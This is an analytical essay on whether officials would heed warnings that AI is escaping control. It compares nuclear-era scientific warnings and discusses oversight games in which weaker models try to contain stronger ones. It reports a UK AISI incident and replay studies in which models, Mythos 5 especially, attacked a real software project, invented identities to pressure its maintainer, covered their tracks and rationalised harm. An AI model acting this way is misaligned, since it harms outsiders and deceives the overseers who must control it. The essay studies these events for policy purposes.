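The US military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.) Anthropic's contracts prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February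 and gave him three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's account. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits on the military at all. The dispute was therefore mainly about who decides how the armed forces use AI, and hardly about whether AI might escape control.

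The government then took three measures beyond ending the contract, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, a March decision by a federal judge in California. President Trump announced that every federal agency would stop doing business with Anthropic. Hegseth announced that anyone who wanted to work with the military must cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The department also designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the judge associated with adversaries of the United States.

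The courts have disagreed about this. The California judge later found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one, under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling allows such a label without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). In late November the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought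 a rehearing likely.

If Anthropic now told the Pentagon that one of its models was resisting correction, officials who had argued in court that the company might tamper with its own model could easily suspect it of exaggerating, perhaps to regain some influence over how the military uses AI. Anthropic might also hesitate to report an embarrassing failure to a department that has already tried to cut it off from customers. Both are inferences, and no public evidence shows that either has happened.

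Michael's speech is at most weak evidence for the first. He dismissed the warning and criticised Anthropic on the same day, but an official with no history with the company might also have dismissed the warning. Distrust of Anthropic is a poor reason to disbelieve Coxon, who was himself criticising the company.

Distrust of AI companies goes well beyond this dispute. One respondent to the IST survey described policymakers as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality", and others feared that dependence on industry experts would let companies shape policy for profit. Officials can partly reduce their reliance on Anthropic's word by asking for the model's records, or for a second developer's reading of them. How a warning is received could also depend on which department receives it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has described the company's trouble with the rest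 of the administration as a "kerfuffle" that is now over, so his department might give Anthropic a fairer hearing than the Pentagon would.

Some judges in the case accept part of what the scientists say. At a hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is close to the premise that developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend. If it is a good reason to distrust Claude, it is presumably also a reason to be careful with the other companies' models that the Pentagon has moved its work to.

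### What else demands their attention

Even officials who trusted the source and accepted the argument would have other AI problems to deal with. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, described five that AGI could create. Jim Mitre directs work on emerging risks at RAND, and he drew the list from a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd:

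1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI could suddenly give one country a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't retaliate.
2. **Systemic shifts.** It could change the balance of power more slowly, in favour of the countries that adopt it best.
3. **Empowered nonexperts.** It could teach people without training to make dangerous weapons.
4. **Artificial entities.** It could act independently in the world, and in the extreme case resist being turned off.
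5. **Instability.** The race to build it could lead to war, even if nobody succeeds.

Loss of control is the fourth item, and the only one in which the AI itself is the opponent. The list isn't a ranking, but it shows how much else the same officials would have to consider. In a later briefing, summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one problem could unintentionally make another worse. For example, a government that paused its most advanced models for fear of losing control might let a rival reach a wonder weapon first. If it raced for the weapon instead, it would have less time to check whether it could control the system, and would probably frighten the rival too. Mitre wants the government to plan in advance for both a loss of control and China getting ahead.

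*AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including the arrival of AGI or superintelligence within five years.

A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, gives some indication of how the wider foreign policy world sees AI. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses collected from 30 April to 16 June 2026, mostly from CFR members and people at partner institutes. The respondents were experienced, but few were serving officials. Only 12 percent of those who named their sector worked for a national government, and 41 percent of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Their answers are therefore better evidence of the advice officials hear than of what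 officials think.

The survey dealt mainly with who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035 and whether countries will agree on rules for it. Within their own countries, respondents worried most about lost jobs, weakening democracy and AI companies capturing their regulators. They listed loss of control of autonomous military systems, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions among the things that could make war between great powers more likely. CFR designed its questions around the balance of power between states and companies, so these answers don't mean that respondents think a rogue AI is improbable.

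Just 5 percent of the experts surveyed thought that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI, while more than 70 percent thought a serious accident would lead to more coherent rules. Brandt and Segal go further in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, calling such an accident the most likely trigger for change. But the question seems to have been about the effect of an accident, not its likelihood, and a similar share expected a binding treaty to have the same effect. If governments do wait for an accident, they will learn from a mild one, but they could learn too late if the damage can't be reversed.

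### The habits officials bring

Neither survey measured how officials reason, so anyone describing their reasoning has to infer it from survey answers, policy documents and cases like the dispute with Anthropic.

Officials seem to look first for a hostile state or group. In the IST survey, 72 percent ranked adversarial misuse of AI, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats to national security. Only 39 percent chose people gradually ceding agency to AI. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic is similar. The model might not do what the military wanted, and the department said it feared that the company would interfere with the model.

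Looking for a human culprit is usually sensible. People were behind nearly every serious attack officials have dealt with, and a foreign intelligence service could try to pass off its own hacking as an AI accident. But if a rogue AI were responsible, officials could waste the first days of a crisis looking for a person to blame. Worse, they might blame the country whose computers the AI happened to be using.

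Security analysts also tend to judge a threat by what an opponent can do and what it intends. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1976 that many conflicts start because leaders misread each other. The same arms build-up can look like aggression to one government and insecurity to another. When the opponent is a state, analysts can at least study its speeches, past wars and intercepted messages. An AI may have no comparable history, and its own account of its goals could be false.

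This could lead officials into two opposite mistakes. One is to reason that a program intends nothing and so can't be much of a threat. Some IST respondents came close to this when they argued that people can still manage systems that have no will of their own, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage while apparently trying to pass a test. The other mistake is to imagine the AI as a foreign enemy, with ambitions and fears, and try to deter it with threats that mean nothing to it. Officials would probably do better to ask what the system will do next if nobody intervenes, and whether its operators can stop it.

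The fear of falling behind a rival has the clearest documentary evidence. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of their respondents complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk and this limits our ability to innovate". But the respondents as a group leaned slightly towards safety. The fear may be stronger in official policy than among the people who carry it out, or IST may have reached the more cautious ones.

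Rivalry with China probably affects how much proof officials demand. Restricting an American model would quickly reduce revenue and perhaps lose the United States its lead over China. If the restriction prevents a disaster, nobody may ever be able to show that it did. Officials might therefore ask for stronger evidence before restricting a model at home than before accusing a rival of losing control of one. Mitre told the Senate that states will act on what they believe about a rival's capabilities and intentions, and that those beliefs may be wrong. Chinese officials, who also fear falling behind, could easily mistake an American warning about runaway AI for a trick to slow them down.

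## How did governments treat earlier warnings from scientists?

Between 1939 and 1985, scientists warned American or British leaders about atomic bombs, the possible ignition of the atmosphere, a nuclear arms race and nuclear winter. The two governments acted most fully on the warning that gave them a reason to build a weapon. When scientists asked for restraint, officials mostly carried on as before. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they show what helped or hindered these warnings, and some of this applies to AI.

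### Uranium, 1939 to 1941

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt he had prepared with the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard. Einstein (1939), in *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, wrote that uranium might become an important source of energy "in the immediate future". According to the Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*, he also raised the possibility of a uranium bomb, which he thought would be too heavy to transport except by ship.

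The economist Alexander Sachs, who had access to Roosevelt, carried the letter, which took over two months to reach him. The Library of Congress (2020) explains that Sachs waited for a meeting because he feared the president would otherwise overlook it. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with Europe, and adds that Szilard and his colleagues thought the president wasn't taking the threat seriously. On 11 October, Sachs read the letter aloud to Roosevelt and added his own comments. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up" and told an aide that this required action.

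Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, said he had formed a committee that included the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy. The committee recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments, but at first approved only $6,000. It had some reason to be cautious, since Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, admitted to the committee that nobody could yet forecast "with any degree of assurance" whether his proposed chain reaction would work.

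In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham gave the British government a much more definite warning. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) pointed out that earlier arguments against a bomb had overlooked uranium-235, the form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. They suggested that about a kilogram of it would be enough for a bomb, if it could be separated from the rest. They calculated that a five-kilogram bomb would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite.

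Their colleague Mark Oliphant passed the memorandum to Sir Henry Tizard, who led the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard had another physicist convene what became the MAUD Committee to check it. The rules barred Frisch and Peierls from joining because they were refugees, so they served as consultants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. The government did not have to trust the two men very much, because other physicists could redo their calculations.

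Those physicists found a large error. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, the committee's report of July 1941 raised the amount of uranium-235 needed to ten kilograms, but concluded that a bomb would still fit in existing aircraft and could be ready in about two years. G. I. Taylor, an expert on fluids, separately calculated the blast. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a draft of the committee's report reached Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, a few days after a report from the US National Academy of Sciences had disappointed Bush. Later that year the American programme moved from research to development.

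Historians at the Nuclear Museum still call Einstein's letter vital, since the committee would not have existed without it. It seems that the letter got the president's attention and the British calculation led the government to fund the work. Washington also had reasons to hurry besides the better argument, since by July 1941 Germany had conquered France and invaded the Soviet Union.

The physicists were right that a bomb was possible but wrong about the race with Germany, which decided in 1942 against a large bomb programme. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger". Nobody in Washington could tell in 1939 whether Germany would succeed, and American officials who now worry that China will build superintelligence first likewise can't tell whether they are right or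 making the same mistake.

Today's warnings about loss of control are closer to Einstein's letter than to the Birmingham memorandum. Scientists can explain why they expect danger, but they have no figure comparable to the ten kilograms. Such a figure would give the level of capability beyond which people could no longer stop a system, and a second team could recalculate it.

### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

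In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that released enough heat to make nearby nuclei fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. This is the closest of the four cases to the fear about superintelligence, because the people running the experiment might have killed everyone, including themselves.

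Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago part of the bomb project. Compton later recalled that they had agreed on the need for more experiments (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024). Meanwhile Hans Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he put it in a 1991 interview that the science journalist John Horgan later published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski then worked it out more carefully at Los Alamos.

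The best-known version of the argument is LA-602, a secret report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, the year after the first bomb test. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would produce energy at a given temperature with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. The fire could spread only if production exceeded loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately assumed a pessimistically high rate. Even then, loss exceeded production at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but it fell to its minimum, a factor of about 1.6, only at temperatures that the bombs of the time couldn't reach.

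LA-602 left open a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and called for better experimental data. In the early 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates and found that nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the measurements.

When the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, its designers were relying on theory that nobody had fully tested. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain, but Teller was a little less so. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had extrapolated further from known facts there. But he was trying to reassure people about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to play up the earlier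 doubt.

In these accounts, physicists both raised the question and settled it. Compton had already bypassed outsiders when he let Fermi build the first nuclear reactor under a football stand at the University of Chicago. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that he chose not to tell the university's president, who would have had to say no. Compton's confidence in Fermi proved justified, but the people with the most to gain from the experiment had decided what risk other people should run. Jacob Coxon accused the AI companies of doing something similar.

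### The "Compton constant"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine. According to her article, he had decided not to go ahead with the bomb tests if the chance of destroying the world was greater than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

The story is doubtful. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that LA-602 contains no probability, nor anything from which one could be derived. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of igniting the atmosphere. He also said Compton had never seen the calculations. When Kent inquired in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". But Compton apparently never corrected the article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with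 everyone's life, and Kent infers that he probably did say it. If so, the figure may reflect the risk Compton considered tolerable, but it isn't evidence of the real danger.

The number has also changed in the retelling. Kent gives three in a million, while Horgan and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) give one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives three in 100,000. The highest figure is 90 times the lowest.

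Engels and colleagues, an MIT group that includes the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark, nevertheless named a quantity after Compton. Their "Compton constant" is the probability that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. Tegmark told the Guardian that AI companies should have to calculate it, and that he had calculated it to be 90 percent. The IST survey of security practitioners also drew on Compton.

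Unlike LA-602, the calculation behind the idea is based on games between language models. Engels and colleagues had a weaker model, the "Guard", try to catch or contain a stronger one, the "Houdini". In one game, the Houdini tried to talk its way out of a fictional company while a third model decided what happened. They rated the players the way chess players are rated, fitted lines to the ratings, and estimated how often oversight would succeed when the Houdini was 400 points stronger in general ability. The estimates were 9.4 percent in the escape game, 10 percent when the Guard had to find sabotage hidden in software, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia, and 51.7 percent in a debate, where a judge guessing at random would score 50 percent.

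The researchers admit that escaping in a game is very different from escaping in reality, and say that more realistic tests are needed before the results can be treated as the real probability. Tegmark's 90 percent is therefore a much weaker estimate than its name suggests. LA-602 was persuasive because the physicists chose pessimistic assumptions and still got a safe answer, whereas the AI result ranges from 9 to 52 percent depending on the game.

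A bomb test like Trinity seems like a single gamble, but companies will keep building new AI systems, so the risk adds up. If each new system carried an independent 10 percent chance of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after seven of them would be about 48 percent (0.9^7). This was also true of bombs to some extent, because each larger design reduced the safety margin calculated in LA-602, and scientists had to reconsider whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

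### The Franck Report, June 1945

By June 1945, Germany had surrendered and the bomb was nearly ready for use on Japan. Seven scientists at Compton's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. The Chicago scientists had more time for second thoughts because most of the urgent work had moved to other sites, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) notes.

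In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues argued that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of an international agreement to control the weapons. They thought the United States would be especially vulnerable in such a race because so many of its people and factories were in a few large cities. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place.

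Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide to Stimson falsely told him that the secretary was out of town. Compton, who was with him, left the report with a covering note pointing out that it did not mention the lives the bomb might save. Compton also sat on the government's Scientific Panel with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. Within days the panel advised that no technical demonstration was likely to make Japan surrender, according to the Atomic Archive. Less than two months later the United States bombed Hiroshima.

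Neither group could test its view, since both wrote before anyone had seen an atomic bomb explode. They disagreed mostly about how Japanese and Soviet leaders would react, which physicists are not trained to predict. Franck and colleagues conceded that they "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". Given conflicting advice from two groups of eminent scientists, officials followed the group they had appointed, whose advice also suited their existing plan.

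A demonstration might not have prevented the arms race that followed. Soviet spies were already inside the bomb project. Even without a demonstration, the United States proposed international control in 1946, under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

The warnings of September 2026 also came from insiders and were partly predictions about politics and competition, and equally qualified people disagreed with them. Officials would do well to separate what AI scientists know about a model from what they believe about how rivals or markets will behave. Compton's handling of the report suggests that a scientist who disagrees with a warning may not be the right person to deliver it, even if he believes officials should hear it. Executives who brief governments about their own models may be in a similar position today.

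### Nuclear winter, from 1983

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous fires, whose smoke might block much of the sun's light. Five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, then estimated the effect on the climate. They reported in *Science* in December 1983 that after a large war, temperatures in the middle of continents could fall to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, around 1 percent of the world's arsenals, might cause a severe freeze if exploded over cities. They called this cooling "nuclear winter".

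Several other teams repeated the calculation. Its inputs were very uncertain, since nobody knew how much of a city would burn, how high the soot would rise or how soon rain would wash it out. The original model also treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or the warmth of the oceans. When Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, they found milder and shorter cooling, and in 1986 they wrote that the most apocalyptic conclusions were now very improbable. Soviet scientists had found a severe winter, but they had adapted their model from an American one, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

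Politics complicated the response to Sagan's warning. He announced the results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, almost two months before the paper appeared in *Science*, and soon published an essay calling for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. President Ronald Reagan was then building up American nuclear forces against the objections of a large peace movement. Critics accused Sagan of starting with his conclusion, and the Soviet government's enthusiasm for the theory hurt his case.

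Congress ordered the Pentagon to study how nuclear war could affect the climate. In March 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied with a short report that accepted that such effects were possible but emphasised the uncertainties. He concluded that the danger made the administration's existing policies of deterrence and missile defence more important.

The theory of nuclear winter may have had more influence in Moscow. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that it had encouraged him to seek arms reductions, though he also had economic reasons to want them. Scientists still disagree about the theory. Since 2007, some researchers using modern climate models have again predicted severe cooling, even after a regional nuclear war, while others think much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

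The debate over nuclear winter is probably the best guide to how a debate about rogue AI would go. Nobody could test the whole theory without a nuclear war, just as nobody can safely test whether an AI could overpower a government. The scientists had an obvious political cause, as some AI scientists have an obvious commercial interest. Even the milder "nuclear autumn" that better models later predicted might have ruined harvests and starved enormous numbers of people, but it was easy to mistake the revision for a refutation. If researchers lower their estimates of the danger from AI, officials should ask whether the new estimates are actually low.

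### What made officials listen

| Warning | Calculation others could repeat? | Independent check? | Who carried it? | Did it suit existing aims? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein–Szilard letter | Not yet | Little | Sachs, whom Roosevelt would see | Partly | A small committee |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum | Yes | Yes, with a large correction | Oliphant and Tizard | Yes | A full bomb programme |
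| Burning atmosphere | Yes | Yes, and it was reassuring | Oppenheimer | The reassurance did | The test went ahead |
| Franck Report | No | No; the official panel disagreed | Franck and Compton | No | Rejected within days |
| Nuclear winter | Yes, but with uncertain inputs | Yes, with milder results | Sagan, through the press | No | No change in US policy |

A calculation that others could repeat helped, but it was not enough, since the nuclear winter warning had one too. A trusted intermediary could get a warning read, as Sachs did, but this did not secure much funding. Of the factors in the table, governments' existing aims matched their responses most closely. No government in these cases gave up a weapon it wanted because scientists had warned it.

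This is partly because of the choice of cases, which all concern weapons during a war or a tense rivalry. Governments responded very differently to the warning that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Chemists proposed the mechanism in 1974, British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and countries agreed to restrict the chemicals in 1987. In that case, scientists had measured the damage, industry was developing substitutes, and no country feared losing a war by acting. How officials receive a warning about AI could therefore depend on whether they think of AI more as a weapon or as a pollutant.

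### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses across the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its risks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) considers these differences more significant than the similarities, partly because AI development is spread over tens of firms and countries. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

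This is right but incomplete, because two of the differences seriously weaken the lessons about persuasion. One is that the physicists shared a theory. Bethe, Teller and any competent physicist in Germany or the Soviet Union would have used much the same equations, and could have found one another's mistakes. AI researchers have no accepted theory that predicts what goals a system will have after training, or what it will do when it becomes more capable, so when two of them disagree, they often have no calculation that would settle it.

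The other difference is who has the evidence. The US government owned the bomb project, so it could assign Konopinski to the problem and build an accelerator when it wanted better measurements. Now AI companies own the models and the records of what the models did. Teller's question would have been much harder to settle if the bomb had belonged to a private firm that kept its designs secret and was about to sell shares.

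Unlike the physicists of the 1940s, people testing an AI model also have to consider that it may detect the test, as Coxon warned, and could then behave differently. Nitrogen fuses at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it.

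## Can a government verify that an AI is escaping control?

A government can check some parts of a warning that AI is escaping control. It can usually find out what a model can do, and often what the model has already done. It is much harder to establish what a model tends to do when nobody is testing it, and nobody can directly check a forecast about systems that don't exist yet. Most warnings mix these claims, so officials should begin by separating them.

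| Claim | Example | How to check it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | This model can break a widely used code | Have someone demonstrate it | The model may never do it unasked |
| Incident | This model attacked a company last week | Inspect the logs and ask the victim | The developer may have the only full record |
| Tendency | This model deceives people when a task is hard | Test it many times, in varied situations | It may behave differently in tests |
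| Forecast | The next model will escape its developer | No direct check | The evidence may come too late |

The most impressive evidence a company can show is usually about what a model is capable of, but whether it would resist correction depends on what it tends to do. Watching a model break a code, for example, doesn't show an official that it is about to escape.

### Checking a capability: the cryptography disclosure

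On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US electronic intelligence service, warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses, which are in the underlying mathematics, while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the flaws do not affect the newer US standards, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers.

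Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed the finding on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Two governments had therefore accepted a startling claim from AI companies, although most outside scientists could not see the evidence.

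They could do so because cryptography is close to an ideal case for verification. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. A post on a cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that a full attack of this kind is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Officials might not need the code, since they could create a new key, keep it secret, and ask the company to recover it.

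This works only when an attack is practical. Anthropic's other July result was a subtler improvement in attacking a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher, and it took more expertise to check. Even a computer-verified proof can mislead people if the theorem is badly stated. The NSA employs mathematicians who can read such work, but no government has a comparable body of experts on the goals of AI systems, or a settled theory for them to apply.

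The confirmation also establishes only that the flaws exist, not how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did. Like the Mythos tests on classified systems, it shows what a model can do on request, and is not evidence that either company is losing control.

### Inspecting an incident: the UK AISI test

On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been testing seven models on hacking exercises, in which an AI has to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. It had given the models internet access and turned off their developers' misuse filters to find the limits of what they could do.

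Staff found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise and attacked a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the model submitted malicious code to the project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer (the person who decides which changes to accept). When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

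The institute reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise using automated scans and expert readers. It found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, about a fifth.

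Investigators could establish these facts with some confidence because they didn't have to rely on the developer's word. UK AISI had run the test on its own machines and kept the transcripts, GitHub had its own records, and the maintainer was a witness. An attack by an unknown party would be harder to investigate, since officials would have to work out who was responsible before they knew whose logs to ask for. Logs can also be incomplete or altered. An AI that edits its public posts to look innocent might also edit any logs it could reach, so the safest copy is one it can't access.

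The incident was only a deviation, since staff ended every run within an hour of the alert and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox into the institute's other systems. But the activity began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so the activity was caught by general security monitoring. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, by early August UK AISI had searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

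### Testing a tendency: the replays

One incident can't show how often a model would carry out such an attack, or what would stop it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore replayed the attack for UK AISI, using a simulator in place of the real internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

On a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for 225 runs per model. Separately, they asked the model directly about the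 maintainer and the limits of its task.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking when it resumed the task, including in all 25 runs with the full 16 clarifications. (Preparing an attack counted as continuing it.) Only a section headed "do not attack" made a large difference, and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs with it. On this evidence, telling the model about the harm hardly changed what it did, whereas a direct prohibition worked 88 percent of the time. That is better than nothing for an official worried about control, but it is far from reliable.

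Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. That result depends partly on the question, because only three of the seven models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour extended beyond this one case. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The figure was 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 percent or less for the other four models. Models from more than one company therefore showed the behaviour, though some did so much more often than others.

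These percentages don't measure how often a model would attack in ordinary use. Every exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, which probably made the models more likely to take desperate measures, and the misuse filters were off. A score of zero also doesn't rule out a low true rate. Claude Opus 5.5 never attempted delivery in 300 runs, but even if the runs were fully independent, a model with a true rate of 1 percent would have about a one in 20 chance of the same result (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a company that ran a million such tasks could see many attacks.

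### Could investigators tell why it attacked?

Governments could only partly verify that an AI is escaping control. In August, UK AISI said that the agent had acted to complete its task, but that the institute could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The prompt doesn't fully explain the attacks, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still acted outside the rules.

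By October, Järviniemi and colleagues had a more specific explanation, which they call "motivated reasoning". During the incident, Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that the maintainer was a simulated character, and in the replays it often gave poor reasons for believing this. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was fake, although many real programmers use them. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. The researchers think the motivation was probably to finish the assigned task, and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions.

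Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also lists motivated reasoning as a cause of the summer's incidents, along with a willingness to take harmful actions and operational security failures.

However, the evidence on motive is much weaker than the evidence on what happened. It comes largely from the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and nobody knows how to confirm that either accurately explains why it acted. UK AISI also lacked the detailed training information it would need to test its own explanation. The investigation therefore supports the premise that developers can't reliably give a model the goals they intend. It gives little support to the idea that Mythos 5 had a goal of its own to protect, since the goal of finishing the exercise would account for everything it did.

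The motive matters to officials because the remedies differ. Clearer limits and better training might fix a model that cheats to finish its task, but a model protecting its own goals might learn to hide them. Even a model that is only trying to finish its task can be hard to monitor. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

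### What stands in the way

UK AISI had its own records, but usually the company has them, so a government may depend on the company to find cases. Anthropic's search for similar cases initially missed one. The company disclosed three cases in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, it found some that the scan had missed, including a fourth case from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other cases as severe.

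If a government had asked Anthropic for a full list in July, Anthropic would have answered honestly but incorrectly. The government could not have checked the answer by hand, because nobody can read 9.2 million transcripts. It would have needed an AI to read them and some reason to trust that AI.

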